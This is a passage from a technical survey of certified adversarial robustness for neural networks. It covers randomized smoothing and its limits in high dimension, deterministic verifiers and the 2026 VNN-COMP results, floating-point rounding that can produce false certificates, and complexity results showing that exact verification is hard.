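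They certified only 100 images, so the 74% could be off by about nine points either way. The two higher figures also require access to the classifier's weights, so someone who can only query it is limited to the first approach.

The base classifier can also be a longer chain of models. Seferis and colleagues apply smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. They add noise to the image, and a second model, the judge, labels each answer harmful or harmless. Because there are only two labels, the usual certificate applies to the judge's verdict. To extend it to actual harmfulness, they assume that the judge errs at the same rate ε in both directions, with ε below one half. If the judge puts a share q of the answers in the majority class, the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 this is 0.94, which is higher than q, so using q directly is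 safe. A judge that mostly mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones would break the assumption, and the certified radius could then be too large.

### An ℓ2 radius in high dimension

All the radii so far are Euclidean. Cohen and colleagues explain that, on images with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 each, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

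The same budget allows only a tiny change to each number when it is spread over the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If they all change by the same amount, each can change by at most 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is 0.66 of a brightness step on a scale of 0 to 255. Stored images can't change by less than a whole step, so a certificate of radius 1 covers no stored image in which every number has changed.

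Researchers often want a per-pixel (ℓ∞) guarantee that the label will stay the same even if every number in the image changes by up to 8 steps. Covering all such changes requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 unanimous copies, σ would have to be about 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white.

For sound, the factor is smaller but still large. A one-second recording of 16,000 samples on a scale from −1 to 1, with σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, has an ℓ2 radius of 0.023. The guarantee therefore holds if every sample moves by up to 0.00018, or about six steps on a 16-bit recorder. The noise has a standard deviation of 328 steps.

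Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise might work better for other distances. Two papers from February 2020 show that it helps little when the perturbation is limited per coordinate. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) consider any noise distribution. They require that, for every base classifier, a label that leads by more than a given share of the votes still wins everywhere in the perturbation set.

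The noise must then hide every allowed shift, because if noisy copies of x and x′ were easy to tell apart, a base classifier could give them different labels. With a limit of ε per coordinate, the corners of the perturbation set are ε√d away from x, where d is the number of coordinates. Hiding shifts of that length requires a noise variance that grows in proportion to d. For a limit of 8 steps, a required lead of half the votes, and an image of 150,528 numbers, the bound implies that the root-mean-square noise is at least 155 steps out of 255. Practical methods need much more noise. The paper that proves this bound concludes that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost optimal.

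In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) fix the noise level and ask how large a radius can be certified. Their main theorem assumes that the noise is independent, symmetric and identically distributed across coordinates, and that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the top two labels. Under these assumptions, the largest certifiable per-coordinate radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. With two labels whose probabilities are 99% and 1%, no such noise can certify a radius more than about three times the one certified by Gaussian noise of the same variance.

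Both results assume that the certifier uses only the network's votes. Someone who knows more about the network might certify a larger per-coordinate radius, but a customer with only query access doesn't have that knowledge.

The theorems also don't imply that smoothing gets worse whenever an image has more pixels. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels replaces each pixel with a block of 16, and averaging over a block divides the noise's standard deviation by four. The larger picture can therefore tolerate four times the σ, which gives four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d is also four times larger, the guarantee per pixel stays the same.

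For changes that depend on only a few numbers, such as a change in playback volume, one can apply the noise to those numbers instead of the whole input and avoid the problem of high dimension.

### Costs, and the case for deterministic proofs

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies, and 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies. Recent work still describes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input as typical. At a thousand queries a second, a customer would wait ten seconds to test 10,000 copies of a recording and would have to pay for every query.

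In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that smoothing requires a prohibitive amount of computation, which has confined most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer. They also object that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees. They instead design a network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which gives a deterministic certificate in one run.

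*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also reports smoothing results on ImageNet, using 2,000 runs per image. The table compares certified accuracies, but small gaps mean little because the networks and test samples differ.

| ImageNet | Guarantee | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Smoothing | – | 49% | 37% | 12% |
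| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Smoothing | – | 71% | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothing | – | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026 | Smoothing | 56% | – | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Deterministic | 41% | – | 22% | – |

The gap at radius 1 is too large for sampling error to explain. Even the smoothed network from 2019 did better at that radius than the deterministic network from 2026, which has up to two billion weights. The deterministic approach also requires building and training a special network, so someone who can only query an existing network can't use it.

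The objection about false certificates is weaker than it looks. When the vote is unanimous, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the chance of a false certificate. Reducing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies, and reducing it to one in a billion triples the number. The chance never reaches zero, so the objection stands for anyone who needs certainty. But deterministic certificates can also fail in practice because of the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues identified.

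The objection that certification takes too much computation is harder to answer, and the fastest methods weaken the guarantee or require more access to the network. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a calculation based on a single run. They treat the network's inner layers as linear near the input and approximate the distribution of its outputs, which makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The calculation needs the network's derivatives, so it can't be used on a black box. The method also computes its confidence bound from samples of the approximate distribution, so the bound holds for the real vote only if the approximation is good enough.

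Zargarbashi and colleagues keep black-box access but give up the guarantee for each input. They tune a test on a set of unlabelled examples so that, on average over future inputs, it approves at most 5% whose label an attacker has flipped. Certification then takes one run instead of 1,950 (choosing the label takes another 50), but the share of ImageNet images with a certificate at radius 0.14 falls from 70% to 56%. This may be enough for a company that handles millions of recordings and can tolerate some errors. A customer who needs a guarantee for one particular recording of "left" still has to run the network on thousands of noisy copies.

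## How is robustness proved when the weights can be read?

Someone who has the weights can prove that the network itself keeps its label, without replacing it by a majority vote. Take a network small enough to check by hand:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose x measures a change to a recording of "left", and y is the score for "left" minus the score for "right". The label is robust if y stays above 0. Queries at −1, 0 and 1 return 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, but they can't rule out a spike below 0 between those points. The formula can, because y bends only where a ReLU switches on, and the two ReLUs switch on at −1 and 0. So y rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1.5 between −1 and 0, then stays flat up to 1.

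Nobody can inspect thousands of ReLUs this way, so verifiers compute a lower bound on y that holds for every allowed x. If the bound is above 0, it is a certificate of robustness.

### Intervals, lines and splits

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a range for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. Here x + 1 and its ReLU both lie between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though the network is robust.

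It fails because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent. It combines the lowest value of the first, at x = −1, with the highest value of the second, at x = 1, but no single x produces both. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, but the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x. The first ReLU is on throughout the range, so it equals x + 1. The second one bends, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it. The line through its two endpoints, called the chord, is (x + 1)/2. Since y subtracts this ReLU, putting something larger in its place can only lower the result:

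y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5.

The proof succeeds, and the bound is exact, because y really is 0.5 at x = −1.

In general, if a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the chord is u(z − l)/(u − l). A proof may also need a line below the ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 2. With α = 0 we get y ≤ x + 1.5, and this bound can reach 2.5, so the proof fails. With α = 1 we get y ≤ 1.5, so the proof succeeds. Good verifiers search for the best slopes automatically.

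In a deep network, the verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input. It can easily minimise that function over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller. The same approach works for any curve that fits between two lines, including the logarithm in the keyword recogniser's front end.

A third option is to split the range at x = 0 and apply the crude interval method to each half, where it succeeds even though it failed on the whole range. On the left half, ReLU(x) is zero, so the lower bound is y ≥ 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. On the right half, the first ReLU is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y ≥ 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

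Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a bound for a region, discards the region if the bound is above 0, and otherwise splits it and tries again. If it finds a real input with a different label, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

Some networks need both lines and splits. The lowest value of

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.2

on the same range is 0.2, but the best bound that lines can give over the whole range is −0.05. After a split at 0, the second ReLU is straight on each side, and lines give bounds of 0.2 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

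### Which methods are complete

All of these methods are sound for exact arithmetic. Intervals and linear relaxation alone are incomplete, because a bound below 0 may mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose.

Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. If every ReLU is fixed on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming (a method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints) finds its exact minimum. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n on/off patterns, so a verifier that splits on the ReLUs will eventually determine whether the network is robust. Mixed-integer programming solves the same problem by representing each on/off choice as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and using a general-purpose solver to search the combinations.

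Complete verification can take a long time. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 × 10^90 activation patterns, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Complete verification is practical only when the bounds eliminate most patterns early.

Verifiers can also split the input ranges, which works well when there are few inputs. For a one-second recording, halving the range of every sample once would create 2^16,000 boxes, so splitting on the ReLUs usually makes more sense for sound and images.

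### A Lipschitz constant from the weights

The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant described earlier, the product of the weight matrices' norms, is useful only if the estimate of each norm is tight. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that simple formulas overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16 on his networks. Across all the layers, these errors multiply to a factor of between 10^4 and 10^10, and no input would get a certificate.

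A better method, Gram iteration, uses one of these formulas, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It first multiplies the matrix by its transpose, which squares the true norm, and repeats this step on the result several times. It then applies the formula and takes one square root for each multiplication, which shrinks the error. For the two-by-two identity matrix, whose true norm is 1, the plain formula gives 1.41. One multiplication brings this down to 1.19, two to 1.09, and twelve to 1.0001. The estimate never falls below the true norm, so it is safe to use in a proof.

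This calculation happens once per network, and after that each certificate takes a single run. But one constant has to cover the whole input space, so the certificates are often smaller than they could be.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests what verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each instance consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and a time limit. Many of the instances concern robustness, but some concern other properties, such as the stability of a controller.

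A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and loses no points for running out of time. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points.

The main track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum of 2,400 points. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won with 2,344. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1,814, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, scored 1,726.

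α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers, which it solved completely. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%.

The entry SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes, because it works without it. It runs a standard attack, then tries linear relaxation, and stops if neither works. It solved 46% of the instances. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, it found 54 proofs, while tools that split found all 139. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark it found none, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain relaxation could handle.

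### Small networks, large networks and last year's results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports results on many of the same benchmarks. The table gives the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved each year, by proof or by counterexample.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
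| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

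Little changed except on CIFAR-100. The gain there is hard to interpret because the designers select images at random, and one year's images may be easier than another's. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, yet its share rose from 56% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100 and fell from 76.5% to 68% on TinyImageNet.

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to prove robustness. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances in 2026, though some of them let only one pixel change and the average time limit was 20 minutes. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. Their designers also removed the easy images, and each instance had a time limit of only 100 seconds.

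An instance counts as solved whether a tool proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so a high share of solved instances doesn't mean that the networks are robust. On CORA, 127 of the 152 instances solved in 2026 had counterexamples. On a benchmark of traffic-sign networks with weights rounded to ±1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of them.

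A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for provable robustness. For a new benchmark, its designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image instances from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance, and 5% timed out. The rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide network for small colour images.

Because of these timeouts, we can't tell from the verifier's results whether the wide network is more robust than a narrower version. The verifier certified the wide network on 60.3% of its test images. It certified the narrower one on 66.0% and timed out on 6.6%. If every unresolved image turned out to be robust, the wide network would be ahead, by 74.6% to 72.6%. The competition used 60 of the harder instances from this collection, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

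### Wrong answers

Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, and its author blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such cases, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

A clean record only means that nobody caught a mistake. The organisers don't usually know the right answer in advance, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If no other tool finds one, a false proof earns 10 points.

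ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may have found a better method, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT's proofs are sound, because its designers excluded images for which an attack found an adversarial example. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT still received 100 points for its claimed proofs, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark to 61.5.

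Some benchmarks are built to catch false proofs. One consists of networks made from logic puzzles with known answers. Another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and α,β-CROWN made its one mistake on it. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output their proofs so that other software could check them.

The competition also includes SobolBox, a tool that treats networks as black boxes. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and in some cases reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 text instances and found that the property held in 433. SobolBox reported 795 of the 1,080 as proven, so at least 362 of its verdicts conflict with α,β-CROWN's.

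### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, increases with x. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, raising x from 15 to 15.00000286 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. The 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so the computer rounds 1 + x up and then divides x by a number that is slightly too large.

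The order of operations also affects the result. Szász and colleagues use the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which is 1 in exact arithmetic. 64-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent 2^53 + 1 exactly, so a computer that rounds down and works from left to right gets 2^53 after the first step and 0 at the end. If it subtracts 2^53 from itself first, it gets 1.

A verifier can therefore prove a result that holds for real numbers but not for the deployed program. If it evaluates the sum by subtracting first, it gets an interval containing only 1, which is correct for real numbers, but the program may add first and get 0. Later layers can amplify this difference enough to change the label. The same weights may run on a phone and a server that add numbers in different orders, so a certificate for one might not hold for the other.

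*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to find inputs that expose false proofs from two verifiers. Szász and colleagues went further and built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. This is hard to guard against because a verifier would have to cover every order of operations the deployed system might use.

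Rounding also makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. In 2025, the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. They published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of one in a million. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under the exact rule, with 190 claimed proofs out of 200. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last.

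The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof aren't penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the meaning of those verdicts still depends on the software.

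### How much rounding matters, and what it costs to cover it

The danger seems to be small for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray looked for false certificates from a Lipschitz-based certifier whose calculations are exact and formally verified. He found some on three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, between 0.14 and 0.3, he attacked every certified test image and found no false certificates.

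The danger is much greater if someone untrustworthy supplies the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then adjusted the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so values of 0.30 and 0.33 both become 0.3125 after the million is added and then subtracted.

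The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of those Murray found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same trick produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total, on a classifier of small colour images. A customer who checked a supplier's network with such a certifier would see nothing wrong.

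One remedy is to verify the network's code instead of its formula. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned the right verdict for 11% and the wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

Murray's own remedy is to keep the proof about real numbers and add an allowance for rounding. The new check requires

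margin − L·ε − E > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant, ε is the radius, and E bounds the total rounding error at the original input and at any other point in the ball. Raising L would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected every false certificate he had found, though its proofs assume a standard way of rounding.

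The allowance reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5% on the digit classifier, but from 46% to 19% on small colour images. Measuring part of the error with a 64-bit run of the network raised the latter share to 33%. With 16-bit numbers, which some specialised chips use for speed, the certifier approved no images.

Rounding affects the colour images more because the allowance for it grows with the size of the input, while L·ε grows only with the radius. The vector length of these images is about 207 times the radius. For a set of handwritten characters the ratio is 35, and the same architecture lost only about one percentage point. A one-second recording with a typical sample magnitude of 0.1 has length 12.6, about 550 times the radius of 0.023 in the earlier smoothing example. For this kind of certifier, rounding could therefore be an even bigger problem with sound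 than with images.

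## Why does no method work for every network and all data?

Even the best verifier in the 2026 competition left some instances unsolved. A better tool might solve those, but the argument against proofs depends on a stronger premise, that no method can cover all networks and all data. This premise conflates three claims: a classifier can't be stable at every input, checking a network can take impossibly long, and training may not produce a stable network even when one exists. Each is true under certain conditions, but none rules out proofs for networks that people design with proofs in mind.

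### Every classifier is unstable somewhere

The simplest definition of global robustness failed because the label must change somewhere between a recording labelled "left" and one labelled "right". Repeatedly halving the segment between the two recordings proves this. The waveform at the midpoint, which contains both words at half volume, also gets some label. Whatever that label is, at least one half of the segment still has different labels at its two ends, and that half can be divided in the same way. The segments shrink towards a single waveform, and every ball around it, however small, contains two different labels, so no method can certify the network at that waveform for any radius.

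Two unrelated recordings with a typical sample magnitude of 0.1 are about 18 apart in Euclidean distance. Ten halvings reduce this to 0.018, less than the radius of 0.023 in the earlier smoothing example. Neither of the two waveforms the search has found can therefore be certified at that radius.

The proof requires a connected input space, so that every point on the segment is a possible input. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, state more generally that a classifier with more than one label on a connected set has a jump. Stored recordings are separate points, but a similar argument works for them. Changing one sample by one digital step at a time can turn the "left" file into the "right" file, and the label must change at one of those steps. The files just before and after that change differ by one step in one sample.

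This doesn't show that any recording a person would make is unstable. If clear recordings of the two words lie far apart, the label can change among mixtures that nobody records. Liu and Hansen discuss such gaps between classes and expect them to narrow as people collect more data.

Certificates are local because a certificate's radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that distance varies from input to input. A new recording of "left" will usually lie hundreds of radii away from any certified recording, so it needs its own certificate. Results on a test set can indicate what share of new recordings from the same source will get a certificate, but not which recordings will.

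Liu and Hansen compare whole classifiers by their class stability, which is the distance from each input to the nearest input with a different label, integrated over all inputs. The Lipschitz constant cannot distinguish between discontinuous classifiers, because it is infinite for all of them. A classifier that changes label once, at the input 0, has positive class stability, whereas one that gives rational and irrational numbers different labels has a class stability of zero.

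### Why exact checking is hard

Anyone can quickly check a claim that a network is not robust by running the network on the counterexample. Problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly form the class NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is called polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it.

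*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is NP-hard by constructing a network from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A or B or not C", can be true at once. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and four ReLUs for each condition. Three of the ReLUs add 1/3 to the output for each part of the condition that is true. The fourth subtracts any excess, so a condition contributes 1/3 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the nearest true-or-false setting.

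With 300 conditions, the output reaches 100 if some setting makes them all true, and otherwise never exceeds 99⅔. A point gets the label "right" if its output is above 99.8 and "left" otherwise. The centre, where every input is 0.5, has an output of −50, so its label is "left". It keeps that label under all changes of up to 0.5 per input exactly when no setting satisfies all 300 conditions. A fast verifier that was always correct would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

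The difficulty comes from the bends in the ReLUs. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, verifying a network with no nonlinear functions reduces to linear programming, which is fast.

Soltanalian shows that verification stays hard after random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/2048, is added to every weight and constant, so the difficulty does not depend on weights that line up exactly. No sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses lists of conditions in which either all can be true together or at least a tenth always fail, so the gap between the two cases grows with the length of the list. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate but stays smaller than the gap.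 With 300 conditions, the noise changes the correct answer with probability below 10^−16.

### Few inputs or few neurons

Networks with few inputs are easier to check, but checking them can still take a very long time. A hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs divides a plane into at most 500,501 regions, and the network is linear on each. The same layer can divide ten-dimensional space into about 2.7 × 10^23 regions. A verifier could check the regions one by one, but the time needed grows roughly as n^d for n ReLUs and d inputs. A method whose time grew as 2^d · n would be far faster, taking only about a million steps for 1,000 ReLUs and ten inputs.

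*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no general method has a running time of at most a function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, and for the simple question of whether the output is ever positive. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time), going through the regions is close to the best possible general method.

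If both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, verification takes polynomial time, though the exponent may be large. Tools solved all the aircraft networks in the verification competition, but those have only five inputs, whereas the keyword recogniser has 16,000.

Limiting the number of neurons per layer doesn't solve the problem either. With one ReLU per layer and one input number, the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, so checking is fast. But *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with four ReLUs per layer and any number of layers, even if the only input is one number between 0 and 1. For two or three ReLUs per layer, the question is open.

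The proof packs a list of true-or-false values into the base-4 digits of the input, using 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or about 0.453. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid codes, and a continuous function needs these gaps to read the digits. Another part of the network detects inputs that are not close to a valid code. With n variables there are 2^n codes, so even a single input number can represent exponentially many cases.

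### Lipschitz constants are hard too

A Lipschitz constant would provide certificates without any search, but Froese and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless all NP problems have fast methods, no fast method can come within a factor of, for example, 1,000 of the true constant for every such network. Multiplying the norms of the layers still gives a valid upper bound, but that bound may be far from the true constant.

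Convex networks might seem to be an exception. A simple one computes

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

where each aᵣ is a vector of weights and nothing is subtracted. Finding the minimum of a convex network is fast. Its steepest slope is another matter. At any input, the slope is the sum of the vectors whose ReLUs are on, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum one can form by choosing some of the vectors. For (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, 0), the best choice is the first two, whose sum has length 5. Adding the third would shorten it to 4.5. With n vectors there are 2^n choices.

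Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (August 2026) that deciding whether this constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. They also showed that the difficulty grows with the number of inputs in the same way as for general verification. Approximating the constant is easier. For any fixed relative error ε, there are methods whose running time is a function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. But as ε shrinks, the running time can't grow only as a fixed power of 1/ε.

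The difficulty of the problem depends on how one measures distance. In the same month, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, proved similar hardness for every ℓp distance where p is a rational number strictly between 1 and infinity. For p = 1, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes, computing the Lipschitz constant of a convex network takes only polynomial time. Das and colleagues cite three other independent proofs of the Euclidean case (p = 2), one of them by an AI pipeline.

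### Networks applied repeatedly

Some systems apply the same network again and again, feeding each output back in as the next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study this for networks with four inputs, four outputs and four ReLUs per layer. Given a convex set of starting points and a convex set of forbidden outputs, can any starting point lead to a forbidden output within T applications? The November paper proves that the answer depends on how T enters the problem:

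- If the size of the problem grows with T itself, the question is NP-complete. It is NP-complete even for a single application.
- If the size grows only with the number of digits in T, the question is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains problems with no polynomial-time method. A 20-digit T can stand for almost 10^20 applications.
- If there is no limit on the number of applications, the question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every such network, however long it runs.

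The undecidability proof uses a network that can run any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its numbers. A verifier for all such networks could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. The proof requires exact arithmetic and unlimited digits. On an ordinary computer, a network whose state is four 32-bit numbers has at most 2^128 states, so the sequence of states must eventually repeat, and the question is decidable in principle.

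These results concern unlimited repetition, so they matter most for controllers that run in a loop and less for a keyword recogniser that processes a one-second recording once. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function doesn't remove the basic difficulty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* also proves that verification with a small tolerance is NP-complete for networks with six units per layer and most common activation functions.

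### What the hardness results leave open

All of these theorems concern the worst networks of a given kind. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. A network built from a 3-SAT list has little in common with a keyword recogniser, and verifiers settle most of the competition's instances. But nobody has proved that trained networks are easy to verify, and current tools time out on some of them in the competition.

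The theorems also don't rule out a method that works for every ordinary ReLU network. For a single run in exact arithmetic, branch and bound eventually settles every case, though it may not finish in a useful time. If NP-hard problems have no fast methods, no verifier can be fast, sound and complete for all these networks. Linear relaxation, for example, is fast and sound but not complete.

### Can training find a stable network?

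Even a perfect verifier is of little use if the network it checks is unstable. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that on some tasks, every network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, although a larger network could be both accurate and stable.

In the simplest version of the task, the input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label depends only on the first number. It is 0 between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on, in ever narrower stripes. In the data, the second number also reveals the label, because it is a tiny value δ whenever the label is 1 and zero whenever the label is 0. A network that computes the second number divided by δ gets every training and test example right. But subtracting δ from the second number of an example with label 1 changes the network's answer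 to 0, even though the correct label is still 1.

A network of the same size can't avoid this by learning the stripes. Along a line, a ReLU network with N₁, N₂, … units in its hidden layers has at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… straight pieces, which limits how often its answer can switch. Once the data fall into enough stripes, the network must get some of them wrong.

The theorem covers any layer sizes and any allowed failure probability p. It applies when the number of training and test examples together is at least

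C · max{p⁻³, [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)},

where C is a constant. Then, with probability above 1 − p, three things are true. Some network of the given size classifies all the examples correctly. Every network of that size gives a wrong answer within distance ε of at least one example, where ε can be as small as one likes but must be chosen before the data distribution. And some other network is correct on all the examples and in a small region around each.

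"Fixed architecture" here means that the number of layers and units doesn't change as the data grow. The result covers every choice of weights, so no network of the chosen size is suitable, and neither training on attacked examples nor using a better optimiser can help. The stable network needs different dimensions, which depend on the data.

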